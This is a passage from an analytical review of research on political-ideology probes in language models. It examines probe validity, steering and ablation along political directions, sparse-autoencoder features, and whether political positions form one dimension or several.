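The European probes did much worse than the American ones, and they may have failed to detect even a member's political group. For any number of groups that don't overlap, a probe that detects only group membership would have a rank correlation of

$$\rho = 1-\sum_k p_k^3$$

where $p_k$ is the share of members in group $k$. Five equal groups would give 0.96. Real groups overlap and differ in size, which changes the exact figure, but 0.415 to 0.667 is low by comparison.

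The European probes also fitted their training data much better than new data. For the best heads, the rank correlation fell by 0.075 to 0.169 between training and test members, compared with 0.010 to 0.023 for Congress. Nourji considers several causes besides the members' rarity in English text. Much of the writing about them is in other languages, they came from 15 countries, and the European left-right dimension may not match the American one. Llama 3.1 did best, which might be because its training was more multilingual, although Qwen had similarly broad training and did little better than Llama 2.

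Nourji bases the case for a shared representation on which heads predict best. The heads' results for Congress and for the European Parliament correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, only a little below the 0.95 to 0.99 between different Congresses. The correlation was 0.48 to 0.62 between the political prompts and the name-reversal prompt, and below 0.25 when Nourji shuffled the labels.

The overlap between Congress and Europe is therefore greater than the overlap produced by names alone. However, the American and European prompts are worded almost identically and both end with "said that", while the name-reversal prompt has a different format. Some heads may rank highly because they carry information about a named person to the end of this kind of sentence. To check this, a researcher could keep the political prompts and train probes to predict something unrelated to politics, such as each member's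 year of birth. If the same heads ranked highest, their ranking would be weak evidence about ideology.

The same head could also separate American and European legislators along different directions, meaning different combinations of the numbers in its activation. Nourji trained a new probe for each parliament, which leaves this possibility open. Applying the American probe to the European members without retraining would test whether the direction is shared.

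### Would the tweet probe work on new authors and issues?

Kim and colleagues used each politician only once, so they always tested their probes on people who weren't in the training half. Tam, by contrast, split the tweets into five parts and tested the tweet probe on each in turn. The dataset includes each author's account name, but Tam doesn't describe keeping all of an author's tweets in the same part. If the split was random, the chance that even ten tweets by one member all ended up in the same part was about one in two million, so almost every author in the test data would also be in the training data.

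A probe could score well without detecting partisanship if the same members' tweets appear in both the training and test data. For example, if a Democratic senator ends every tweet with the same hashtag, the probe can learn to associate that hashtag with Democrats and classify the senator's other tweets correctly. A better test would train on some members and test on others. If the AUC stayed near 0.935, recognising authors would explain little of the result.

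In 2019, the computer scientists John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. A researcher gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which label belongs to which word. Selectivity is the gap between the probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task.

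The shuffled-score check that Kim and colleagues used rules out luck in choosing the best head, but it doesn't measure memorisation. Each politician appears only once, so a probe can't memorise a politician's random score in training and use it again in the test.

A researcher could easily build a control task for the tweets by assigning each member of Congress a random party, keeping it for all of that member's tweets, and retraining the probe on the same split. An AUC near 0.5 on these random parties would mean that recognising authors contributes little, while an AUC of 0.8 would make the original 0.935 much less impressive. A high AUC is possible because the probe has 4,096 weights and Congress has only a few hundred members at a time.

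A probe can also do well by detecting topic, if Republicans tweet more often about the border and Democrats about voting rights. Tam found some evidence of this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. One of the most important Republican features was activated by attacks on the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and an important Democratic feature by tweets about voting rights and democracy. For each of these features, the 30 tweets that activated it most all came from one party. Tam describes such features as political talking points, which combine a subject with a position on it.

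Measuring the AUC within a single topic would remove part of this confound, because a probe that detected only the topic would score 0.5 on tweets that were all about immigration. But a probe could still have learned that "illegal aliens" is a Republican phrase and "undocumented immigrants" a Democratic one. If the researcher left every immigration tweet out of the training data, the probe would have to classify those tweets using something it learned from other topics, such as taxes or guns, and that is much closer to what "ideology" means.

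The same data would also allow a test over time, because the tweets cover years when each party was attacking a president from the other side. A probe trained on tweets from Donald Trump's presidency might treat criticism of the administration as Democratic. If it then misclassified Republicans' attacks on Joe Biden as Democratic, part of the direction would reflect opposition to the president.

Tam defines the direction as whatever separates the two parties' tweets and leaves the distinction between party and ideology to later research. That definition is sound for a study of partisan language, but it would be a mistake to treat the direction as a ready-made ideology scale.

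### Does the direction also track truth?

Models may represent truth and left-wing positions in overlapping ways. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during preference alignment, on popular datasets of truthful and untruthful statements. The resulting models tended to lean left. Existing open-source reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left, and larger ones leaned further.

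The evidence may favour the left on some of the disputes used to measure lean, or the datasets may contain topics or wording that the models associate with the left. Fulay and colleagues raise the choice of datasets as an open question. Their 2024 experiments measured the scores that reward models give to text, so they don't show that truth and politics share a direction inside current language models. Kozlowski and colleagues' truth probe, which assigned high probabilities to disputed claims that liberals tend to endorse, comes closer to showing this, but the same two explanations could apply to its results.

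A small overlap between the truth and political directions could distort political scores. Suppose each direction has length 1 and the cosine between them is −0.3 (0 would mean they are at right angles). If a true statement is 2 units further along the truth direction than a false one, and they differ in no other way, the true statement's political score is 0.6 lower. That would make it look more liberal, even if both statements were about the boiling point of water. An auditor should therefore check that the political probe gives the same average score to true and false statements about chemistry or geography.

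Political facts allow a stricter test. "Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming" is true, and liberals cite it more often. "Most gun deaths in the United States are suicides" is also true, but supporters of gun rights cite it more often. Replacing "suicides" with "murders" makes the second statement false and more useful to supporters of gun control. If the probe measures politics, the true statement about guns should score further right than the false one. If it mainly measures truth, the true statement may score further left.

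Probes trained on politicians' names have less opportunity to learn such a link, since a name is neither true nor false. The problem could still appear when an auditor applies the probes to sentences.

### Can memorised scores explain the news outlets?

The best reply to these doubts is that the probes Kim and colleagues trained on politicians also predicted the political ratings of news outlets. Memorised voting scores and party memberships can't explain this, because outlets have neither. Recognising individual politicians' style can't explain it either, because the prompts contained only the outlets' names and a fixed sentence.

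However, the probes may detect only roughly which side an outlet is on, since correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 don't require a finely graded scale. A probe that sorted outlets into two equal groups, left and right, and ordered each group at random would score 0.75. With three equal groups for left, centre and right, it would score 0.89. Correlations within each group would show whether the probes can also tell a moderately conservative outlet from a very conservative one.

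Reputation is a more serious alternative explanation than memorised scores, because people describe both Fox News and Republican senators as conservative, and models learn from those descriptions. A direction based on reputation would still be useful for placing well-known people and organisations, but it would be less reliable for a policy that few people have labelled as left or right, which is where an auditor most needs a measure. Researchers could test for reputation by writing unattributed statements on unfamiliar proposals, having people from both parties rate them from left to right, and checking whether the probe puts the statements in the same order within each topic.

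## Does a model act on the political direction inside it?

A probe could measure ideology perfectly and still pick up something the model never uses when it writes. Researchers train probes outside the model, and the model's later layers may combine the same numbers differently. In the earlier two-number example, the probe's weights were 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose the next layer responds only to the first number minus twice the second. Adding 0.4 to the first number and 0.2 to the second raises the probe's score by 0.2, but it changes the quantity the next layer uses by 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0. The model would write the same words, so an auditor could learn nothing about its answers from a lean measured along this direction.

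### Adding or removing a direction

To find out whether a direction matters, researchers change it while the model writes and see what happens to the text. Steering adds the direction to the activations. Kim and colleagues replaced the activation $x$ of an attention head with

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ holds the probe's weights, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that head's activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and side of the push. A positive $\alpha$ pushes toward the conservative end. They did this for every token the model wrote, in all of the most predictive heads at once.

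Ablation removes the direction. If $\hat\omega$ is the political direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat\omega)\,\hat\omega$$

The probe in the example scores the activation (−2, 1) at −0.6. With $\alpha=2$ and $\sigma=1.5$, steering adds (1.2, 0.6) and gives (−0.8, 1.6), which scores 0. Ablation gives the same result for this activation, but not for activations with other scores, because steering adds the same vector to every activation while ablation sets every score to 0.

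Steering shows how the model responds to a shift in its activations along the political direction, but that shift may be far larger than any that ordinary text produces. Ablation, which removes the direction, is more relevant to an audit because it tests whether the model's ordinary output depends on that direction. It can still miss a dependence if the model also holds the same information elsewhere.

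### Steering essays on nine issues

Kim and colleagues generated 1,134 essays on nine issues with three models. They used seven steering strengths, from −30 to 30, and varied the number of steered attention heads across six values, from 16 to 96. Each essay began with the issue and "I believe that". GPT-4o rated the essays' slant on a seven-point scale. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average ratings of ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans).

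In all three models, steering further right produced more conservative essays. The correlation between steering strength $\alpha$ and the rated slant was 0.609 for Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.405 for Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.394 for Vicuna-7b. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, and less well on free speech and trust in science. A steered essay could also keep the model's original position alongside the new one. At $\alpha=20$, Llama 2 wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

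Strong pushes damage the text. When $\alpha$ was beyond ±30, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of the essays coherent. But damage alone wouldn't make essays more liberal when $\alpha$ is negative and more conservative when it is positive, so the direction seems to have political content. Pushing the model along this direction also worked on two events that took place after Llama 2's training data ended, a law on nuclear energy and the 2023 car workers' strike, with correlations of 0.479 and 0.470. Llama 2's essays supported the nuclear law whichever way the researchers pushed the model, but they discussed climate and marginalised communities when it was pushed left, and dependence on Russia and China when it was pushed right.

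In the same experiments, steering heads in the first 21 layers of Llama 2 gave a correlation of 0.540, but steering heads in the remaining layers gave −0.022. Yet a head in layer 26 predicted legislators' scores at 0.840, the seventh-best of all 1,024 heads. The middle layers may already have determined what the essay will argue, leaving later heads with a copy of the information that no longer affects it. An auditor who chooses a head only for its predictive accuracy could therefore pick one that has no influence on the text.

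Gurgurov and colleagues also changed models' stated positions by steering attention heads. The effect held in several languages and when they paraphrased the prompts.

### Steering with the tweet direction

Tam steered the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B on 150 prompts by shifting its activations along the direction learned from politicians' tweets. Each shift was 15–30% of the activation's length. Tam made the shifts at layer 18 because the direction was stable by then and enough layers remained to act on the change. This table paraphrases five of the results.

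| Unfinished phrase | Pushed left | Pushed right | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | Provide fairer, more effective care | Be a nightmare for taxpayers | Be a step back for patients and doctors |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | Raise pay for 41 million workers | Cost the average family $1,200 a year | Help workers but risk some jobs |
| Repealing Obamacare would | Be reckless | Raise costs for people who are already ill | Cause a public health crisis |
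| Packing the Supreme Court would be | A grave threat to democracy | A power grab by Trump, though a larger Court is constitutional | A disaster for democracy |
| Bernie Sanders represents | Progressives and the working class | The radical left | Vermont in the Senate |

Pushing the model left or right reversed its stance on Medicare and the minimum wage. On Obamacare, it opposed repeal either way but changed its register, quoting a Democratic senator when pushed left and citing medical associations when pushed right. It also invented quotations. Even the weakest rightward push produced one in which the Republican congressman Mo Brooks predicted a tax rise of 20–30%, which Tam could not trace to anything Brooks had said. The invented quotations were mostly attributed to people on the side the model was pushed toward, so the direction seems to include information about who says what. This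 fits the suspicion that the direction partly reflects reputation.

In the Supreme Court example, steering had the opposite of the expected effect. Most supporters of adding justices are Democrats, but steering left produced opposition to the idea, and steering right produced an attack on Donald Trump and a defence of a larger Court. Tam later acknowledged that such reversals sometimes occurred, but gives examples and no counts, so it isn't clear how common they were across the 150 prompts.

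The direction also affected the model's answers to some questions that don't mention politics. When Tam asked for the best places to move to, the model recommended Portland and Seattle after a leftward push, and Oklahoma City and Omaha after a rightward one. Its advice about cars and home energy barely changed.

These pushes were very large compared with the differences between real texts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured an average activation length of about 35 at layer 19 of the same model. If layer 18 is similar, Tam's smallest push was about 5 units long and moved the projection score by about 5. The average scores of Republican and Democratic tweets differ by only 0.166, so the push was roughly 30 times that difference. This estimate is rough, because activations can be shorter while a model is writing. Even if the push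 was half that size, the experiment shows that a very large push changes the text, but not that ordinary differences along the direction do.

Removing the direction gave uneven results. The text about Sanders became a plain biography, but Medicare for All got a conservative description and the repeal of Obamacare a liberal one. Tam suggests this may be because the model has a left lean spread throughout its weights, partisanship occupies more than one direction, or later layers rebuild the signal from other information. A general left lean would not explain the conservative text about Medicare for All or the Supreme Court text, which Tam counts as left-leaning although it argues against adding justices.

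An ablation test also requires a comparison with the text the model writes without intervention. In Tam's later work, the same model, unaltered, completed "Medicare for All would" with a neutral description of the policy. Removing the political direction therefore seems to have made the completion of this phrase more partisan, unless the two experiments presented the phrase differently.

### Does the direction matter for other tasks?

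A direction that affects essays may not affect other political tasks. In 2025, Zhang used Kim and colleagues' method to learn a direction from legislators' names in three models, then steered the models on three new tasks.

In the first task, Llama 2 judged whether 240 statements, which GPT-4o mini had written in the names of 40 legislators, leaned liberal or conservative. It labelled most of the statements conservative when steered left and liberal when steered right. Zhang interprets this as the model judging each statement from its own new position, much as a partisan might. The table shows the correlation between $\alpha$ and the average label for different numbers of steered heads.

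| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

According to Zhang, a negative number means that a leftward push produced more conservative labels. But Zhang describes coding conservative labels as −2 and liberal ones as +2, which would give the opposite sign, so the calculation probably used the reverse coding. Each correlation was calculated from only seven averages, one for each strength, so a figure near −1 shows that the labels changed steadily, but the change could be small.

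Zhang concludes that Llama 3.1 doesn't separate its own position from its judgement of bias, because steering it left usually made it label more statements liberal. But the correlation changes sign when Zhang steers 32 heads, so no single explanation fits all of Llama's results. The same intervention can evidently have opposite effects in two models, or in one model with different settings.

When Zhang asked Llama 2 to rewrite the statements neutrally, steering shifted the rewrites in the expected direction. Steering left added phrases such as "systemic oppression" to a statement about transgender rights. Steering right made the rewrites more conservative but sometimes incoherent.

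Simulated voting was much harder to steer. Zhang told each model to answer as a liberal or a conservative, and asked in 40 ways whether that person would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The liberal persona overwhelmingly chose Biden in all three models, however strongly Zhang steered them. The conservative persona's choices shifted in the expected direction in Llama 3.1 and barely changed in Qwen. In Llama 2, steering to the right made the conservative persona more likely to choose Biden.

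In a 2026 thesis, Zhang describes even the Llama 3.1 shift as weak and inconsistent. Voting may depend on other information, such as what the model has learned about the candidates. The instruction to answer as a liberal may also move the activations so far that steering adds little. Later training may discourage strongly conservative answers, too.

A simpler explanation for the liberal's answers is that the model knows American politics. Its reply began "The person would most likely vote for", so it had to predict how a described voter would behave. Any model with that knowledge should answer "Biden" for a liberal, whatever its own lean. The task mostly tests political knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about whether the direction affects votes. Asking for a vote on a specific bill, without assigning a persona, would be a better test.

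### Balanced text with a right-leaning score

To see how turning a base model into an instruct model affects the political direction, Tam ran both models on the 84 unfinished phrases from *The Neutral Mask* and projected their activations onto the direction learned from tweets.

The scores were much less spread out in the instruct model, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.235 in the base model. The base model's scores ranged from −0.5, for the phrase about the ACLU, to 1.253, for the one about the Heritage Foundation, while the instruct model's ranged from −0.011 to 0.388. The ACLU and Heritage Foundation phrases and one about access to abortion account for about 44% of the base model's variance. Without these three, its standard deviation would still be about 0.18, two and a half times the instruct model's.

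Prompt formatting could also reduce the spread. Developers usually wrap an instruct model's prompt in special markers. If the last token was one of these markers, all 84 activations came from the same token in the instruct model but from different words in the base model. Measuring both models at the same word would rule this out.

The instruct model still averaged 0.169, further right than the average Republican tweet. To find out why, Tam split the score into parts with a sparse autoencoder. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe this kind of network with two equations:

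$$a = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first turns an activation $x$ into a long list of features $a$, most of them zero. The second rebuilds the activation from those features as closely as possible. Each feature adds its own direction, and the network always adds the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$. Tam trained the autoencoder on the tweets' activations at layer 18, expanding 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features and allowing only 64 to be active at once. An earlier version without that limit had more than 27,000 features active for a typical tweet, which made them useless for explanation.

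Because the rebuilt activation is a sum, the projection score is a sum too:

$$\underbrace{0.169}_{\text{score}} \approx \underbrace{0.114}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{0.041}_{\text{features}} + \underbrace{0.013}_{\text{error}}$$

Tam explains the constant, which makes up 68% of the score, as the average position of the autoencoder's training tweets. But Tam also reports that Democratic tweets average −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080, and no mixture of the two can average 0.114, the value of the constant. Tam may have measured the tweets and the phrases from different zero points. If so, the phrases are only about 0.055 to the right of the average tweet, and to the left of the average Republican tweet. If the zero point is the same, the constant is also part of the tweets' scores, so it can't explain why the phrases score higher.

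The features nearly cancel out. For a typical phrase, about 34 features push the score right by a total of 0.232, and about 30 push it left by a total of 0.191. One feature, number 32143, contributes about 0.033, which is 79% of the difference but only 14% of the total rightward push. The tweets that activate it most strongly cover subjects from Afghanistan to fentanyl, but they share a formal style, with numbered points, statistics and cited sources. Eighteen came from Republicans and two from Democrats.

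Tam concludes that the instruct model scores further right partly because it writes in a formal style that Republicans used more often in these tweets. This is plausible, and it shows how a probe's score can reflect style rather than politics. But if the tweets and phrases share a zero point, the gap between the phrases and the average tweet is about 0.17, and this feature explains at most a fifth of it.

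### Did later training cut the link?

Tam argues that later training left the political direction in place but cut its connection to the text. Five features that Tam linked to political content, such as attacks on Biden or support for progressive laws, were inactive in the instruct model for all 84 phrases. They were sometimes active in the base model, though one was also active for phrases about a healthy breakfast and buying a car.

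Tam then had both models complete 12 phrases while steering them along two of these political features, three style features, and the full direction. A push along the feature for attacks on Biden made the base model complete "DEI programs in the federal government are" with "a joke". The instruct model still described what the programmes aim to do. But some of the base model's partisan text had little to do with steering. The model called access to abortion "a right, not a privilege" with or without a progressive push.

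The measured scores moved by the same amount in both models. This was inevitable, because adding a vector to an activation changes its projection by a fixed amount, whatever the model does next. The result therefore doesn't support Tam's view that the internal representation still responds.

The comparison also doesn't show what later training did to the direction. Tam trained the probe only on the instruct model, and accepts that the base model's scores therefore can't be interpreted as partisan. The base model could have its own political direction, different from the instruct model's.

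Tam's earlier experiments with the full direction are stronger evidence against the claim that training cut the link between the direction and the model's output. Pushing the same instruct model along the full direction reversed its stances and produced partisan quotations, which should not have happened without that link.

The single features may have been too weak. At the highest strength, the full direction moved the score by 12.00, but no single feature moved it by more than 1.46, about an eighth as far. To match the strongest single feature, Tam would have to steer along the full direction at a strength of about 0.73 instead of 6. If the instruct model's text stayed balanced under such a small push, the failure of the single features would be little evidence of a broken link between the model's internal direction and the text it writes.

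Tam may also have chosen features that recognise political text without helping to produce it. Arad and colleagues found that the same feature rarely does both. In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, features in the early layers mostly tracked the input, those in the late layers mostly affected the output, and those in the middle did little of either. Steering worked two to three times better after they discarded features with little effect on the output. Tam selected features by how well they separated the parties, interpreted them from the tweets that activated them, and steered at layer 18 of 32, near the middle.

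Individual features can steer this instruct model. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified a feature linked to descriptions of what AI can do, such language appeared in recipes and explanations of car engines. They tested strengths up to 10 in this model, while Tam stopped at 6. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also warn that a feature's label may not describe its effect. In a small Qwen model, strengthening a feature labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself eventually replaced the disclaimers with a contemplative, philosophical voice.

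Tam's results fit a more modest conclusion, that later training taught the model to write balanced text and made it harder to steer. To test whether the link between the political direction and the model's output is broken, a researcher could train a separate probe on each model and steer each along its own direction, gradually increasing the strength. Steering along random directions of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. If the instruct model turned partisan only at a higher strength than the base model, training would have weakened the link without breaking it.

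### Why do surveys find a left lean?

Surveys have found instruct models further left than their base versions, whereas Tam found balanced text and scores to the right of zero. The difference in models may explain part of this gap, since Tam tested only Llama 3.1 8B and the surveys included much larger ones. The format probably matters more, because survey questions force a choice. The replies to real users' questions were mostly neutral, but liberal answers still outnumbered conservative ones, so a model can write balanced text on most questions and lean left on the rest.

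The internal score also measures something different from a survey answer. Tam recorded it at the end of the unfinished phrase, before the model had written anything, so it may reflect how the model processed the phrase rather than the position it then expressed. And because the direction reflects how politicians write, the probe could score an answer supporting a higher minimum wage as Republican if its prose is formal.

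An auditor could check this by giving a survey to a model with published weights and recording the projection score as the model chooses each answer. The auditor would then remove the direction and repeat the survey. If the answers moved toward the centre, the direction would be contributing to the model's lean. If they stayed equally liberal and still made sense, the lean would have to come from somewhere else in the model, and the projection score would be the wrong way to measure it.

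## How many dimensions do political positions in a model need?

Using a single projection score means assuming that left and right form one line for every subject, from taxes to abortion. Political scientists' tests show that one line is nearly enough to describe votes in Congress, but not public opinion in most countries.

### How roll-call researchers count dimensions

The most direct test is to count correctly classified votes. Suppose legislators cast 1,000 yes-or-no votes, and guessing that everyone votes with the majority gets 700 right. If a one-dimensional model gets 900 right and a two-dimensional model gets 910, the first dimension removes 200 of the 300 errors, and the second removes only 10 of the remaining 100.

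A second dimension will almost certainly improve the fit somewhat, because it gives the program more numbers to adjust. For the House of 1999–2000, it would add 1,513 numbers, with a position for each of 440 legislators and a slope for each of 1,073 votes. Some of these will fit accidents in the voting record. Researchers can check for this by hiding a tenth of the votes, estimating the one- and two-dimensional models from the rest, and comparing their predictions for the hidden votes. A dimension that captures only accidents won't improve those predictions.

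A scree plot is a quicker check. The analyst measures how similarly each pair of legislators votes, breaks the resulting table into components and plots how much variation each component explains, from largest to smallest. The curve usually drops steeply and then flattens, and only the components before the bend are worth interpreting.

### Why Congress looks one-dimensional

A single dimension correctly classified 89.9% of choices in the House of 1999–2000, so a second could correct at most the other 10.1%. But legislators can hold two-dimensional views and still cast one-dimensional votes. For example, a party's members may agree about taxes but disagree about immigration. If its leaders control the agenda and never schedule a vote on immigration, the voting record won't show the disagreement. If they schedule one and press members to vote together, the record shows another party-line vote.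 *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of how users of the platform X rate fact-checking notes, also concludes from roll-call research that a low number of dimensions can reflect the voting environment rather than the voters' preferences.

An auditor's prompts determine which issues a language model takes positions on, much as an agenda determines what legislators vote on. In *When Models Refuse*, Kabir (2025) presented 126 political statements to Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B under nine conditions. Each condition paired one of three personas (the model's own, a liberal or a conservative) with liberal arguments, conservative arguments or no arguments. In a factor analysis of Gemma's answers, the first factor explained 58% of the variation and the second 11%. Kabir concluded that one left-right dimension was dominant enough to justify placing the answers on a single scale.

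However, the conditions may have produced much of that dominance. Eight factors explained all of the variation, as one would expect if the analysis compared the nine conditions, since nine points can vary along at most eight directions. Six of the nine conditions told the model to answer as a liberal or a conservative, so a large left-right factor was likely whatever the structure of the model's own positions. The figure also depends on whether the factors are rotated. After Kabir rotated them to make them easier to interpret, the first explained only 37% of the variation.

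### Publics divide along several lines

Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, trace the single axis to studies of the US Congress in the 1970s. To see whether it describes ordinary people, they combined 1,378 questions from 12 international survey programmes and the election studies of 17 countries, including 152 bridging items that appeared in more than one programme. They then used an item response model to place 2.13 million people in 155 countries on five dimensions: social liberalism, economic left-right, commitment to democracy, anti-elite sentiment, and the role of religion in government.

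The researchers chose these five dimensions and assigned the questions to them, so the findings are the correlations between the dimensions, not their number. Across 96 countries, the median correlation between a person's social and economic positions was 0.01. The correlation was highest in the United States, at 0.54, followed by Canada at 0.48 and the Netherlands at 0.37. In Hungary it was −0.16, so economically right-wing Hungarians were slightly more socially liberal than average.

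Noise in the scores can't explain the low median. Ibrahim and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.70 for the social scale and 0.74 for the economic one. If the published correlations include this noise, dividing them by $\sqrt{0.70\times0.74}\approx0.72$ to correct for it would raise the American correlation to 0.75 but leave the median at about 0.01.

The main political division also differs by region. Social liberalism was the sharpest division in 31 of 47 countries in Europe and Central Asia, and economics was the sharpest in 16 of 27 in Latin America. In Sub-Saharan Africa it was most often anti-elite sentiment, though surveys there covered fewer of the other dimensions. A single axis built on American votes would miss much of this variation, which could be one reason probes did worse on the European Parliament than on Congress.

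A language model may connect economic and social positions more tightly than people in most countries do. In the ten countries where the two were clearly correlated, the correlation rose from 0.12 among the third of people least interested in politics to 0.28 among the most interested. People who follow politics closely probably write much of the political text that models learn from, and much of that text is about the United States.

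Simulated respondents do seem simpler than real ones. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) gave models the profiles of 3,268 adults in Chile, France and Brazil and asked the models to choose between the same pairs of policies those adults had faced. They then placed people and policies on a two-dimensional map. In the main comparisons, the simulated people's positions had only 0.4–10.5% of the variance of the real people's. Some of the variance among real people may be noise, because each person made only 20 choices.

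The simulated Chileans were also easier to sort into left and right. Using choices and demographic details, a classifier correctly identified the side of 67% of real people and 93% of those simulated by Qwen3 32B. But the prompt had told the model where each person stood on a left-right scale. When the prompt left this out, the classifier's accuracy on simulated people fell below 57%, which is what always guessing the larger group would achieve. The clear left-right split came from the prompt, and it didn't make the simulation accurate, since the model matched the real person's choice only 52% of the time.

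### Does the tweet probe need more than one direction?

Tam argues that Llama 3.1 8B represents partisanship in several dimensions. The simplest political direction is the average activation for Republican tweets minus the average for Democratic tweets. At layer 18, this direction separated the parties' tweets with an AUC of only 0.715, while the trained probe's direction reached 0.945. Tam concludes from this gap that one axis through the two averages can't capture the representation.

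Another explanation needs only one direction. A mean difference takes no account of how much each number varies within a party, so a number that varies a lot for unrelated reasons can swamp a useful one. Suppose that an activation has two numbers, which vary independently within each party:

| | Gap between party averages | Standard deviation within each party |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 2 | 1 |
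| Second number | 2 | 5 |

The second number might reflect a tweet's length, which differs slightly between the parties on average but enormously from tweet to tweet. The mean difference gives the two numbers equal weight. Their sum has a gap of 4 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+5^2}=5.1$, so the parties are 0.78 standard deviations apart. For bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, the AUC depends only on this distance $d$:

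$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(d/\sqrt{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. Here the AUC is 0.71. A trained probe learns to give the second number only 1/25 of the first one's weight. Its score has a gap of 2 + 2/25 = 2.08 and a standard deviation of 1.02, so $d$ is 2.04 and the AUC is 0.93. The example comes close to both of Tam's figures, although a single direction contains everything these activations reveal about party.

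Tam's probe is a single direction, so one direction is enough to reach its AUC of 0.945. Party labels are poorly suited to finding more directions, because when two groups' activations have the same bell-shaped spread, one direction always separates them as well as possible, however many political subjects the model distinguishes.

An auditor could remove the probe's direction and train a second probe on what is left, but the second probe's success would not show how many political dimensions are needed either. In the example, the second probe would reach an AUC of 0.61 by using tweet length. Finding a separate dimension for economics or culture requires labels for positions on those subjects.

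### Do more features mean more dimensions?

Tam's results with a sparse autoencoder are a second argument for several dimensions. The autoencoder's code, with 64 features active at a time, predicted party with an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, compared with 0.935 for the raw activations. By the last layer, the two AUCs were about equal. Tam infers that partisanship is spread over many directions in the middle of the network and is concentrated in fewer features later.

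Features are more like individual roll-call votes than like dimensions, though. A single dimension described most of the House's votes in 1999–2000, whatever their subject. Similarly, a model could have separate features for gun rights, tax cuts and border security that nearly always push its answers in the same political direction.

Kabir counted the features that were active at least once across the 126 statements and found 18,458 in Gemma 2 9B and 4,412 in Llama 3.1 8B. The average statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. When Kabir steered the models to the right, Gemma gave more conservative answers, while Llama mostly refused more often. Removing 71 political features from Gemma also made it refuse more often. Kabir takes this as evidence that some refusals come from missing political representations rather than safety rules.

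The count is weak evidence about the models because it includes every feature the statements activated, political or not. It also depends on the autoencoder. Tam trained two kinds on the same language model, and one had hundreds of times as many active features as the other. Kabir compared autoencoders with the same number of available features, but different teams trained them, and the one for Llama came from the base model. The removal experiment is more informative, though removing 71 random features would show whether the refusals depend on political content.

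### Do economics and civil liberties have separate directions?

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, tested four political topics separately. They had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines. On economics, the left-leaning statements stressed equality and the right-leaning ones stressed markets. The statements on civil matters contrasted liberty with authority, and two other sets covered foreign affairs and social change. The researchers then learned a direction for each position in eight models.

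The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point opposite ways. If a model had one left-right line, its economic-left and civil-right directions would have a cosine of −1. In layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the cosine was 0.85. Perhaps the model was detecting support for government action, which economic equality and civil authority often share. By layer 28, the cosine had fallen to −0.17. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so −0.17 suggests that the two directions were mostly separate but shared a weak left-right element.

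A single left-right probe did about as well as separate probes on statements like those used in training, but worse on statements based on other questionnaires. Hu and colleagues conclude that separate probes capture finer political distinctions. This supports scoring subjects separately, but GPT-4o wrote the training statements from a few keywords, so the directions may partly track the vocabulary of "equality" or "authority". Statements by people who were never given those keywords would be a better test.

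### When training on one subject moves the others

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small dataset, can test causally whether a model's positions on different subjects share a dimension. If they do, training the model on economics should change its answers about criminal justice as well. Otherwise, only its answers about economics should change.

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) reports an early version of this test. Researchers trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of Llama 2 7B on openly partisan answers about one topic, then asked each version about six. The table shows, for each topic, how many percentage points higher the share of right-leaning answers was in the right-trained version than in the left-trained one.

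| Topic of the questions | Trained on guns | Trained on the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 88 | 57 |
| Economy | 55 | 90 |
| Gender | 17 | 35 |
| Immigration | 30 | 41 |
| Race | 30 | 53 |
| Science | 21 | 35 |

Positions on every topic moved, as they should if the topics share a dimension. But if that were the only dimension, the ratio of the effect of training on the economy to the effect of training on guns should be roughly the same for every topic. For the four topics that neither dataset covered, the ratio is between 1.4 and 2.1. For guns it is only 0.6, because each dataset had an extra effect on its own topic. These results fit a shared dimension plus something specific to each topic.

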